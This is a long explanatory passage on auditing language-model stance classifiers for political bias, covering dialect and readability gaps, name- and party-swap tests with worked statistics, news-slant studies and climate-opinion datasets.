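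The paper's abstract presents a weak result for one model as a finding about language models in general. It cites the association of African American dialect with opposition to Trump as an example of significant stereotyping, but the results section reports "very little bias" on dialect. Only one of the five models, FLAN-T5, showed this association, and the paper describes it as small. FLAN-T5 also linked standard English with opposition to Biden.

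Chance could account for much of the rest. The average gaps, ignoring direction, were 9 points for Mistral, 8 for Llama and FLAN-T5, 7 for Falcon and 4 for GPT-3.5. The earlier estimate that chance alone would produce gaps of 4 to 6 points assumed a recall of 0.8, but less accurate models have noisier results. At a recall of 0.5, the range is about 5 to 8 points, which includes Falcon's average gap.

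Drawing 1,000 samples doesn't remove this uncertainty. The samples can include different tweets in standard English, but they all reuse the same 339 tweets in African American English. If those tweets are unusual, every sample is unusual in the same way. The error bars in the paper's charts show how much results vary between these samples. Results would vary more if each sample used a fresh set of tweets.

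A gap between the two groups of tweets might also reflect informal spelling, which the tagger may mistake for dialect. The paper's example of African American English contains the spellings "wat" and "u", which are common in casual writing by many groups. Speakers of the dialect could check a sample of the tagger's decisions, and an auditor could compare tweets that are equally informal. The researchers also warn that not all African Americans use the dialect and not all its users are African American.

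None of this shows that the models treat African American English fairly. The test was too small to rule out a gap of several points for any one politician and stance. Adding more tweets in the dialect would improve the test far more than drawing more samples from the same tweets.

### Simple and complex writing

For reading difficulty, the researchers used the Flesch reading-ease formula:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

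A score of 80 or more counted as easy, 60 to 80 as medium, 30 to 60 as difficult, and anything lower as very difficult. The formula was designed for longer passages and is erratic on short posts, giving very different scores to sentences that few readers would find much different. "Tax it now" scores 119 (easy), "Tax polluters now" scores 63 (medium), and "Tax corporations now" scores 35 (difficult).

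The researchers mainly used posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama. They added a set of tweets about Trump and Biden, which were shorter than the posts.

The largest gap was in posts about marijuana. Among posts opposing it, Mistral's recall was up to 40 points lower for posts in simple language than for the others. GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 also tended to miss opposition in simple language, and Falcon did so to a lesser extent.

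The 40-point gap is large but probably comes from very few posts. The website data contain 626 posts about marijuana, 29% of them against. If easy posts were as common on this topic as on the others, about 19 of the posts against marijuana would be easy. Comparing those 19 with three other groups of 19 gives a margin of error of about 26 points. The gap is also one of the most extreme of the 240 that the audit produced (from six targets, four levels of difficulty, two stances and five models). Several models shared the link between simple wording and support for marijuana, so some link seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

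The errors also don't all lean the same way politically. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to read complex posts as opposing gay rights, while GPT-3.5, Mistral and FLAN-T5 tended to read them as supporting Obama. All five models were less likely to find opposition to Biden in the most complex tweets. The gaps were close to zero on abortion. A classifier that relied on writing style could favour the left on one target and the right on another.

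Falcon had the largest average gap for reading difficulty, at 20 points. Mistral and FLAN-T5 had 12, GPT-3.5 had 8 and Llama had 7. With groups this small, chance alone would produce roughly 4 to 7 points, so the results for Llama and GPT-3.5 are weak evidence of bias. Falcon's gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but its F1 scores were about 0.5, close to guessing between two labels, so few people would have reason to use it.

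The paper attributes the gaps to stereotypes about people who write simply or elaborately. The gaps could instead arise because simple and complex posts contain different arguments. Someone who writes "my brother smoked and look at him now" leaves the reader to infer opposition, while a long post about public health may state it outright. The classifier might miss the stance in the first post because it is implicit. An auditor could separate these explanations by having people rewrite the same posts in simpler or more complex language and confirm that the stance is unchanged. If the classifier's labels still change, the wording is the cause.

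### Neutral answers and refusals

Some models in this audit often gave replies other than "favor" or "against", the only two answers the instruction allowed, as the P-Stance results showed earlier. The paper counts these replies as "neutral", and the table gives their share for all three sets of posts.

| Posts | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 7B | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Stance tweets | 22% | 61% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |
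| Debating website | 15% | 37% | 6% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Tweets about Trump and Biden | 66% | 64% | 20% | under 1% | under 1% |

The paper doesn't explain how it treated these replies in the equal opportunity gaps. If it left them out, as it did for F1, Mistral's results for the tweets about Trump and Biden cover only about a third of the posts, or around 14 tweets per politician and stance at each level of difficulty instead of 40. If it counted them as misses, the gaps partly measure how willing a model was to answer.

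The paper also doesn't report the coverage gap between the groups, so Llama might have answered "neutral" more often for one dialect than for the other. An auditor reporting coverage should separate three kinds of reply: a statement that the author is neutral, a refusal to judge, and a reply in the wrong format. A better prompt or extraction program may fix formatting errors. Refusals need a closer look because a model may refuse when a post contains insults or slurs. If one side's posts contain more of them, the classifier will miss more of that side's opinions.

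Rewording the prompt does not reliably fix this bias. Kotte tested four versions on the abortion tweets, and every model labelled too few tweets "against" with every version, falling 14 to 43 percentage points short of the true share of 67.5%. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's share of "against" labels from 43.9% to 37.1% but raised Qwen's from 43.9% to 46.1%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's share to 53.9% and lowered Qwen's to 40.7%.

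These models are small, and the newest dates from 2024. The results are a reason to test whether a current model overuses "neither", but they don't predict how often it will.

### News articles and more recent models

Audits of more recent models have mostly used news articles, which the models classify as left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist. These audits test how well models detect an article's slant rather than its author's stance towards a named target, but they are still useful evidence about whether models recognise both sides equally well.

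Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 12,000 articles rated by AllSides, which classifies American news by political slant. The sample had equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 0.462 |
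| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 0.448 |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | 0.398 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 0.397 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 39.6% | 0.380 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 33.5% | 0.299 |

Even the best model disagreed with the reference on more than half the articles. The commercial models strongly overused "centre", and most open models did so to a lesser extent. Ceron and colleagues found the same tendency in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

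Overuse of "centre" is a skew only if it affects one side's articles more than the other's. Kennedy and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 as an exception with a left-wing bias, but in the same sentence they place its ratings to the right of the reference, so the direction of its errors is unclear. They suggest that cautious safety training may explain why models overuse "centre", but this is a guess because they didn't vary the training.

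Some of the disagreement may come from faulty reference labels. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* points out that researchers often label articles by publisher alone. A plain report of a court ruling in a conservative newspaper would then count as right-leaning, and a model that sensibly called it "centre" would be marked wrong. An auditor could check for this by asking people from both sides to rate a few hundred of the articles on which the model and the reference disagree, with the publisher's name hidden.

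The people labelling the posts shouldn't see the model's answer first. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 participants judged the slant of news articles. Explanations from GPT-4 made them more confident and more consistent with one another, but also drew them towards its labels where these differed from the publisher's rating. The participants may still have been right, since a publisher's rating can be wrong about a given article. But labels collected this way would make the model look more accurate than independent labels would.

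Scores were much higher in a study of television news. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and treated ratings below 40 as liberal and above 60 as conservative. Compared with human labels from an earlier study, these classifications had a macro-F1 of 0.783. The model is unlikely to explain the better score, since GPT-4o is older than GPT-5. The material, prompt and labels also differed.

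With a numerical score, if too many items fall in the middle, the auditor can move the cut-offs and see how recall for each side changes. Moving them from 40 and 60 to 45 and 55, for example, would shrink the neutral band. If liberal segments clustered just above 40 and conservative ones well above 60, the original cut-offs would miss liberal segments more often than conservative ones. The auditor should choose new cut-offs on one set of items and test them on another.

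Tone also affects judgements of slant. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared models with AllSides' experts on 9,830 articles. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.50 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.55, but GPT-4o-mini reached 0.72 after extra training on the task.

Chatterjee then estimated how much an article's sentiment towards Trump affected its rating, on a scale with left at 0, centre at 1 and right at 2. Moving from the lower quartile of sentiment (fairly negative) to the upper quartile (fairly positive) shifted the experts' rating to the right by 0.14. The shift was 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.32 for Llama and 0.16 for the trained model. The two untrained models therefore seem to rely more on praise or criticism of Trump than the experts do. A conservative article that attacks him, or a liberal one that reports one of his successes, could mislead them.

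The size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% interval for the experts' figure runs from just below zero to 0.27, which includes GPT-4o-mini's estimate. Llama produced both the ratings and the sentiment scores, so any mistakes it made about an article's tone might also affect its rating of that article and exaggerate the link. An auditor can test the pattern more directly by collecting conservative criticism of Trump and liberal criticism of Democratic politicians, then checking whether the classifier assigns these articles to the wrong side more often than other articles from the same authors.

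## Testing by swapping names and parties

In a swap test, the auditor changes only a name or party in a text and checks whether the classifier's label changes. Comparing real articles can't isolate this effect because they differ in other ways too. For example, conservative and liberal critics of Trump use different vocabulary and arguments, so if a classifier misreads one group more than the other, the cause could be the vocabulary, the arguments or the authorship.

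### Running the test

The auditor starts with statements about one target. Some should be clearly in favour, some clearly against, and some hard to call. Each statement then gets one version for each party and one with no party. For the target "immigration", three versions of an invented statement might read:

> We want an asylum system that is fair and orderly.

> We Greens want an asylum system that is fair and orderly.

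> We in the Freedom Party want an asylum system that is fair and orderly.

As in a labelled-post audit, each version should go to the classifier in a separate request. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) describes an early audit that usually presented seven versions of an argument in one conversation, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones.

The auditor should also send each request several times, because some labels change between runs on the same text. The repeats measure this noise but don't enlarge the sample, so ten runs on 200 statements still test only 200 statements.

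The basic result is a difference between two shares:

Name effect for "favour" = share labelled "favour" with the name − share labelled "favour" without it

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 200 statements "favour" with no party and 104 with the Greens' name, because 30 statements moved into "favour" and 6 moved out. The effect is +12 points. With a for the moves in, b for the moves out and n for the number of statements, its approximate 95% margin of error is:

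1.96 × √[ a + b − (a − b)² / n ] / n

The margin of error is 5.6 points. With two separate sets of 200 statements it would have been 9.7 points, so using the same statements twice makes the test considerably more precise. The auditor should report all 36 changes as well as the net gain of 24. If 20 statements had gained the label and 20 had lost it, the measured name effect would be zero even though a fifth of the labels had changed.

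The version without a name shows whether naming anyone affects the labels. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) attributed posts on X to three Spanish party leaders and had a language model judge them while playing various invented citizens. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming either the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party VOX lowered it by 0.19. Comparing only the first two names would have suggested that neither had any effect. The University of Zurich's news release *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* likewise recommends asking a model the same question with and without the source.

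A name can only have a political effect if the model recognises it. Before their experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked the model 20 times about each leader and about three made-up names. It named the leaders' parties correctly every time and never claimed to recognise the made-up names. Without such a check, an auditor could mistake the model's ignorance of a minor politician for even-handedness.

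### What a swap test can and can't isolate

If two versions of a post differ only in the name, and the model's outputs for them differ by more than they vary between repeated runs, the name must have caused the difference. An audit using labelled posts can't establish this. A swap test also needs no reference labels, so it is easy to repeat whenever the model changes.

But without reference labels, the auditor can't tell which of two labels is correct. A classifier that labelled every post "neither" would pass the test. So would one that misclassified posts that used one side's slang, as long as it gave the same wrong labels under every name. The test therefore complements the comparison of labelled posts but can't replace it.

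The swapped name can identify the author, as in the asylum statements, or the target. If the target changes from one politician to another, the question to the classifier must name the new one, and praise should still count as "favour". Ng and colleagues instead kept the same target and reworded its name.

### Four parties and 200 immigration statements

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) is the most direct test of how party names affect stance labels. The study reused 200 statements about immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. It presented each statement without a party name and with each of four party names: the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the radical-right Freedom Party.

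The models had to decide whether each statement conveyed a positive or negative stance on immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear. The paper calls these labels sentiment, but the task was stance classification with "positive" in place of "favour". GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B each labelled all 1,000 versions ten times, with every request in a fresh session. The researchers took each model's most frequent label for each version, which left 4,000 labels to analyse.

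The table shows how each party name changed the probability of each label, in percentage points. The People's Party row and the Freedom Party's "neutral" figure are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Party named | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| People's Party | −2.2 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
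| Freedom Party | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The direction of each party's effect matches that party's reputation on immigration. The People's Party effect is small and was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for differences between statements.

The statements came from an experiment with human coders in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017). Ten people each labelled the 200 statements, which were randomly attributed to a party or to no party. The coders chose more positive labels when a statement was attributed to the Greens and more negative ones when it was attributed to the Freedom Party. Naming either of the two centre parties had no detectable effect. According to the abstract, coders were *less* likely to call Freedom Party statements anti-immigration, but Vallejo Vera and Driggers found the opposite when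 they re-analysed the data, so the abstract is probably misworded.

People and models differ most clearly on the centre parties. In *LLMs as annotators*, the journal version of the study (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), adding the Social Democrats' name moved 18% of GPT-4o's labels from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative. Human coders changed their labels in both directions at similar rates, as they would if most of the changes were ordinary disagreement.

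That version also tested 200 statements on less divisive subjects. The statements came from parliamentary debates and press releases in a sentiment dataset. The researchers found no systematic difference between the parties, but GPT-3.5 gave more negative labels when *any* party was named, and GPT-4o gave fewer. An auditor who tested only one party could have mistaken either effect for partisan bias.

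An audit that swaps party names should therefore focus on subjects where the parties have well-known, opposing positions, and cover each subject separately. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so measuring the size of the effect in a current model requires a new test.

### Why the Green effect is both 13.9 and 45.6 points

The preprint also reports that the Greens' name raised positive labels by 45.6 points. Both figures come from the same labels, but they differ because one statistical model treats the statements as interchangeable and the other does not.

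The analysis uses ordered logistic regression, which places each statement on a scale and divides the scale into negative, neutral and positive with two cut-offs. A party name moves the statement along the scale. The probability of a positive label is:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(upper cut-off − statement effect − party effect))

The first version leaves out the statement effect. Its upper cut-off is 0.33 and the Green effect is 0.56, so the probability rises from 42% to 56%. This rise is the average across the 200 statements, many of which are so clear that no party name could change their label.

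The second version gives each statement its own effect, and the published figure applies to a statement in the middle, with an effect of zero. The cut-off is now 1.78, and the Green effect of 2.19 raises the probability for that statement from 14% to 60%. By the same formula, the probability rises from 90% to 99% for a clearly positive statement with an effect of 4, and from 0.3% to 2.7% for a clearly negative one with an effect of −4.

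So 13.9 points is the better guide to how far the Greens' name would shift the total for these statements, while 45.6 points shows how far it could shift a borderline one. The Green effect for human coders was 22 points, which is comparable to the 45.6 because both come from the same kind of analysis. Comparing 22 with 13.9 would wrongly make the models look less sensitive than people.

Even that comparison may exaggerate the difference. A slight push on a borderline statement will completely switch the answer of an annotator who always answers the same way, whereas the answers of ten people with varied judgements will shift more gradually as a group. The two Llama models were almost perfectly consistent between runs. An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the plain difference in shares, first for all statements and then separately for clear and unclear ones.

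### Politicians' names and gender

In *Pro-Woman, Anti-Man?*, Li and Zhang (2024) found that stance classifiers tended to label sentences with male nouns "against" and sentences with female nouns "favour". Tests with politicians' names have mostly measured sentiment, so they are only indirect evidence of bias in stance detection.

In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested the Polish sentiment model discussed earlier by giving it politicians' names on their own, in neutral sentences and in politically charged ones. The model scores how positive a text is from 0 to 100. The names alone scored between 42.3 and 56.6.

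The table compares politicians from the liberal Civic Coalition with those from the conservative United Right, which was then in government. Positive figures mean that Civic Coalition politicians received higher scores, after adjustment for gender.

| Text given to the model | Original model | Retrained without texts naming these politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | +5.8 | +1.6 |
| Neutral sentence | +3.7 | +0.9 |
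| Political sentence | +2.3 | +0.8 |

Scores varied much less between politicians in the political sentences (standard deviation 1.3) than in the neutral ones (4.4). Words such as "support" and "against" gave the model more information, so the name affected the score less. After retraining, the differences between parties were no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, but the analysis covered only 22 politicians and could easily have missed a small difference.

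Neither public trust in the politicians nor the tone of the tweets that named them explained the gap. This supports the researchers' view that much of it came from the labellers, but the evidence about the labellers' own politics is limited. All 15 who answered a questionnaire supported gay and lesbian people's freedom to live as they choose, while they were divided over whether the government should reduce income differences.

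The much larger test by Elbouanani and colleagues put politicians' names into news sentences as targets, using seven models and six languages. The sentences were evenly divided between positive, neutral and negative. For each one, the researchers measured how much the predicted sentiment varied across the names, then averaged the results:

Inconsistency = (1/m) × Σ H(Yᵢ)

Here m is the number of sentences, and H(Yᵢ) is the entropy of the labels that sentence i received. Entropy is zero if every name produces the same label. It is 0.47 bits if 90% of the names produce one label and 10% another, and 1 bit if the names divide equally between two labels. Like RStd, this measure doesn't show which political side the bias favors, so the researchers also compared average sentiment between political groups.

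Larger models were more accurate but also showed stronger political differences. For instance, Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B treated far-right politicians more negatively than smaller models in the same families did. Choosing a classifier by accuracy alone could therefore increase the effect of names. The differences were also larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so results from one language are not a reliable guide to another.

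The researchers checked that politics was the cause by replacing each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the differences between political groups disappeared. Women's names still received slightly more positive labels than men's, while Russian and other non-Western names received more negative ones. Since women made up a larger share of the left-wing politicians, gender explained a small part of the apparent political gap. An auditor comparing parties should choose politicians of similar gender and background, or include invented names as a second control. The Polish study had only two women in its sample, so its researchers could do little about this problem.

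### Tests of what a model supports

Some swap tests ask the model for its own judgement. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, told models to vote for or against real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The researchers attributed each motion to every party in turn and compared the votes with those cast when no party was named:

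Entity Bias Index = (1/n) × Σ [vote with party named − vote with no party] × 100%

A vote for the motion counts as 1 and a vote against as 0. If naming a party turned 150 of 1,000 votes from "for" to "against" and 50 the other way, the index would be −10%.

Right-wing and far-right parties lost support most consistently, especially from GPT-4o mini. Other effects had little to do with ideology. Llama 2 7B became more supportive of motions from almost any party, and Mistral 7B became less supportive of nearly every Norwegian party but showed little such effect in the Netherlands or Spain. The paper reports both positive and negative bias for the same model and party, but its formula gives only one number per pair, so the charts appear to count positive and negative changes separately.

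Like answers to a political questionnaire, these votes don't show how a model would classify someone else's stance. A model could vote against every VOX motion and still label VOX's stance on each one "favour". The posts attributed to Spanish leaders have the same limitation, because Yeste and colleagues measured whether the role-played citizens supported a message. An auditor could turn either design into a stance test by asking the model what position the text's author takes towards a named policy and keeping everything else the same.

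### Is a party name evidence or a source of bias?

Vallejo Vera and Driggers discuss the sentence "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." The Greens would probably mean it as a promise of help, and the Freedom Party would probably mean it as a promise of restrictions. A reader who knows Austrian politics would use the party to interpret the sentence, and it isn't obvious that a classifier should do otherwise.

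Probability theory partly supports this use of a party name. Suppose 90% of the Greens' statements on immigration are in favour of it, compared with 10% of the Freedom Party's. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to write a particular vague sentence, the probability that it is in favour remains 90% for the Greens and 10% for the Freedom Party. If opponents are 20 times as likely as supporters to write a particular blunt sentence, the Greens' odds of 9 to 1 in favour become 9 to 20, a probability of 31%. The Freedom Party's probability falls below 1%, so "against" is the better label for both parties.

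A model that infers soundly should therefore use the party name to interpret vague statements but not clear ones, and the Austrian results partly fit this pattern. Models were most likely to change a label if it had been neutral without a party name. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer likewise concluded that human coders relied on party names when a statement was ambiguous. But the two OpenAI models also changed labels from positive to neutral under the Freedom Party's name, more often than people did. These changes are harder to defend because the models had already found a position in the wording.

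The main objection to using the party is that it can make research circular. A political scientist might use a classifier to label manifestos and find out whether the Freedom Party has softened its position on immigration. If the classifier treats the party as hostile to immigration by default, it will label the party's vague statements "against", and the party's position will appear unchanged. It would also hide disagreement within a party, because it would give dissenters' ambiguous statements the party's usual label.

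The assumption can also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared their role-played citizens' rankings of the three leaders with those in 48 Spanish opinion surveys. The order matched in every survey up to June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff, but the match weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025.

Loi defends considering the source when judging how strong an argument is, a task related to stance detection. When a reader can't check a claim directly, it can matter who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it, so ignoring the source discards evidence. Loi wants explicit rules for when a source should count, and objects to models that apply contradictory rules in different conversations without explaining why.

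The instructions to a stance classifier should state whether it may consider the speaker's party. If they say to judge only the wording, any change in the label after a party swap, beyond the usual noise, is an error. If they allow the party as context, the annotators should see it too, and the auditor should check whether it brings the classifier's labels closer to theirs for every party, since an improvement for the Greens alone would still be a skew.

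The original Austrian instructions did not say whether to consider the party, so the effect on vague statements could reflect reasonable inference. Vallejo Vera and Driggers then told the models to ignore the party. The effect persisted, which was plainly an error under the new instruction, and the positive shift for the Greens and Social Democrats grew. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier will ignore party names when the prompt tells it to, and should repeat the swap test with that instruction included.

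### When the name doesn't fit the text

A swap can produce an implausible statement. If an invented manifesto says "We Greens will shut the border to every asylum seeker tomorrow", a model might treat it as sarcasm or a quotation from an opponent. The label could then change because the party and policy are an unlikely match, even if the model has no general tendency to interpret Green statements favourably.

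Loi reports a case of this in ratings of arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 scored an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing at 0.65 out of 1 when no source was named. It scored the same argument at 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, then co-leader of the Social Democrats, and its explanation was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's tradition. The score therefore reflected doubt that she would make the argument, even though the wording was just as persuasive as before.

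Such mismatches also affect newer models, and their effect can depend heavily on the text. In a later experiment that Loi summarises, GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument at 0.36 when it came from the anti-war group CODEPINK and at 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. The average gap of 13 points describes neither argument well. An auditor of stance detection should therefore report each party's effect separately for supportive and hostile statements.

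Some clues to authorship are easy to remove. Elbouanani and colleagues kept only sentences that a new name would not make false or ungrammatical, which ruled out phrases such as "US President Donald Trump". Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed party labels and references to neighbouring sentences from the Austrian statements.

The content of a political post can still point to a particular leader after the names are removed. Yeste and colleagues replaced the names of leaders and parties with placeholders, but a post that spoke for the government still fitted only Sánchez. A keyword check flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one leader's name, and it missed more implausible attributions than it caught. The researchers kept the flagged posts because removing them would have left too few, and they analysed true, plausible and implausible attributions separately.

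Before running the test, an auditor can ask people from different parties to rate how believable each pairing of name and statement is. If the name effect appears only in pairings they find absurd, it may have little influence on real posts. Restricting the test to statements that any party could have made would overstate the effect on ordinary posts. Such statements tend to be vague, and a party name has the most influence on vague statements, whereas many ordinary posts are clearer.

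An auditor can use real texts to check whether the effect matters in practice. If the swap test shows that a classifier reads Green statements as more favourable to immigration, the auditor can collect the unusual statements in which Green politicians call for tighter limits or the Freedom Party welcomes foreign workers. The classifier should label each statement with and without the party named, and the auditor should compare both sets of labels with human ones. If recall falls when the party is named, the classifier is misreading politicians who depart from their party's line.

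## Auditing classifiers of climate opinion

A classifier of climate opinion can measure belief that climate change is real, concern about it, or support for a specific policy, such as a proposed carbon tax. Many people who believe climate change is real and serious still oppose such a tax, so an auditor has to establish which of the three the labels refer to before counting errors.

### Belief, concern and policy

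Three invented posts show how the answers can come apart:

> Yes the planet's warming and yes it scares me. This carbon tax will still bankrupt my mum before it cools anything.

> Not convinced the climate's doing anything odd. But tax carbon and cut my income tax? Where do I sign?

> A carbon tax, while the Arctic melts? Pathetic. Bin it and shut the oil fields.

| Author | Climate change is real | Climate change is a serious concern | This carbon tax should pass |
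|---|---|---|---|
| Fears for mum's bills | Favour | Favour | Against |
| Wants an income tax cut | Against | Against | Favour |
| Wants the oil fields shut | Favour | Favour | Against |

A perfect classifier of concern would label all three posts correctly for concern, but every label would be wrong if read as a stance on the tax. Suppose 1,000 posts about the tax include 600 by worried supporters, 250 by worried opponents and 150 by opponents who aren't worried. Anyone who treated concern as support would report that 85% of the posts favour the tax, when only 60% do. A test set labelled for concern would not reveal the problem, because the classifier would score 100% on it.

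The reverse mistake is to count opponents of the tax as climate deniers, which would mislabel two authors who are alarmed about the climate. The author who wants to shut the oil fields opposes the tax from the left, so an auditor can't treat every "against" label on a climate policy as right-leaning.

Most public datasets measure belief or concern. SemEval's target, "climate change is a real concern", combines the two. The Global Warming Stance Dataset, from *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020), labels statements in the news by whether they treat climate change as a serious concern. *A Multi-task Model for Sentiment Aided Stance Detection* (2022) divides tweets between believers and deniers. *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) labels memes by whether their creators seemed convinced that climate change is real. *Towards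 Fine-grained Classification of Climate Change related Social Media Text* (Vaid, Pant and Shrivastava, 2022) introduced Climate-Stance, a set of tweets whose target, "climate change prevention", mixes belief, concern and policy.

| Dataset | Texts | Meaning of "favour" | Favour | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, climate target | Tweets | Climate change is a real concern | 335 | 26 | 203 |
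| Global Warming Stance Dataset | Statements from US news | Climate change is a serious concern | 777 | 400 | 873 |
| ClimateMemes | Memes from Reddit | The creator is convinced that climate change is real | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Climate-Stance | Tweets from a 2019 UN summit | Concern about climate change, or support for action | 2,990 | 373 | 414 |

None of these sets has a named policy as its target. It is also unclear how well a classifier trained on one kind of climate target works on another. *Cross-Target Stance Classification with Self-Attention Networks* (2018) put SemEval's climate tweets and 40,852 tweets about an Australian mining project in one "environments" domain, as separate targets. But the mining tweets were unlabeled, so the researchers could not measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

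### SemEval's 26 sceptics

A classifier that always answered "favour" would be right on 59% of SemEval's climate tweets. Only 26 of the tweets are opposed, which is too few to measure how well a better classifier finds sceptics. A recall of 0.7 on those 26 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The official test set contains only 11 of them, which widens the margin to 27 points.

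An auditor should count the labels in the original files, because secondary sources can be wrong. *Chain of Stance* (2024), for example, lists 335 climate tweets as against and 26 as in favour, which is the wrong way round.

The "against" label also covers different kinds of scepticism. *A Semi-Supervised Approach to Detecting Stance in Tweets* (2017) quotes a tweet labelled "against" that begins "ONE Volcano emits more pollution than man". The tweet's writer disputes human responsibility but might still accept that the climate is changing. Another tweet acknowledges a drought but is labelled as taking no stance, since people on either side could notice one.

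Opposition may be harder to detect than support because people often express it indirectly. Mohammad and colleagues found that, across all the SemEval targets they studied, 27% of opposing tweets gave an opinion about something other than the target, compared with 5% of supporting tweets. A classifier that recognised only direct statements would therefore miss a larger share of opposing tweets. SemEval includes too few climate sceptics to show how large this effect is for climate.

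### The Global Warming Stance Dataset and its annotators

Luo and colleagues collected many more sceptical statements. They extracted opinions that were attributed to someone in 56,000 articles, published by 63 US news outlets between 2000 and April 2020. They would keep only "global warming is serious", for instance, from "Mistaken scientists claim that global warming is serious". Annotators then judged whether 2,050 of these extracts agreed with the target, disagreed with it or were neutral. With 400 extracts labelled "disagree", a recall of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

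Each span received eight judgements from a pool of 398 people. Agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.54 and 0.64, and some spans received all three labels. One was "The global warming debate is over", which could come from a scientist who considers the evidence settled or from a sceptic who thinks the scare has passed. Another was a statement that warming would open parts of the Arctic Ocean to shipping and drilling, which could be meant as a warning or as a benefit of warming.

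Knowing the speaker would often make the stance clear, but the annotators saw only the span because Luo and colleagues wanted to study separately how journalists present their sources. A classifier in ordinary use would probably receive the whole sentence, so an auditor would need new labels for whole sentences.

The instructions also let a writer's views on policy affect the label. Annotators could choose "disagree" if the writer opposed something aligned with the target, so a claim that a carbon tax would ruin the economy might count as denying that climate change is serious.

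#### How party affected the labels

Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree". Luo and colleagues had expected Republicans to choose it more often, because someone who thinks the threat is exaggerated may read a mild statement as alarmist. Women were about 1.04 times as likely as others to choose it. Both effects are small. If other annotators chose "agree" for 38% of the spans, Republicans would choose it for about 40%.

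The researchers estimated these effects with a model like the one in the Austrian study of party names, but with a separate term for each annotator:

Position on the scale = leaning of the statement + leaning of the annotator

In the model, an annotator's expected leaning depends on characteristics such as party, gender, age and education. Most annotators rated 30 to 50 statements, and eight annotators rated each statement, so the model can distinguish an annotator who often chooses "agree" from a statement that most people would label "agree".

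However, the model gives each annotator one leaning for all statements. If Republicans chose "agree" more often for statements about disasters but less often for statements about costs, the two tendencies would partly cancel. The small average effect therefore doesn't rule out larger effects on particular subjects.

#### How the researchers combined the judgements

To produce the final labels, Luo and colleagues used another model, which gives each possible label a score:

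Score = v × fit of the label to the statement + (1 − v) × annotator's habit of choosing that label

The value v, called vigilance, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the statement to 1 for someone guided only by it. The probability of each label is proportional to e raised to the label's score.

Suppose the fit is 2 for "agree", 0 for "neutral" and −1 for "disagree". An annotator with a vigilance of 1 would choose "agree" 84% of the time. An annotator with a vigilance of 0.5 and a strong habit of answering "neutral" (a habit score of 2, with 0 for the other labels) would choose "agree" 45% of the time and "neutral" equally often. A "neutral" from the second annotator is weak evidence against "agree", so the model gives it less weight.

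The correction made little difference to the final labels, which matched those from an older method about 97% of the time. It also can't remove the effect of an outlook that most annotators share, because the model would treat their shared reading as the meaning of the statement. About 46% of the annotators were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. The individual judgements are public, so an auditor can compare the two parties' labels. Each statement had fewer than two Republican annotators on average, so the comparison is useful only across many statements.

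Party may not be the best way to group annotators, either. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, grouped judgements by labelling pattern in this dataset and another about media bias. On the media-bias data, their best method produced 19 groups, and only seven of these differed clearly in political make-up from the annotators as a whole. An auditor who compares only Republicans with Democrats could miss other stable disagreements.

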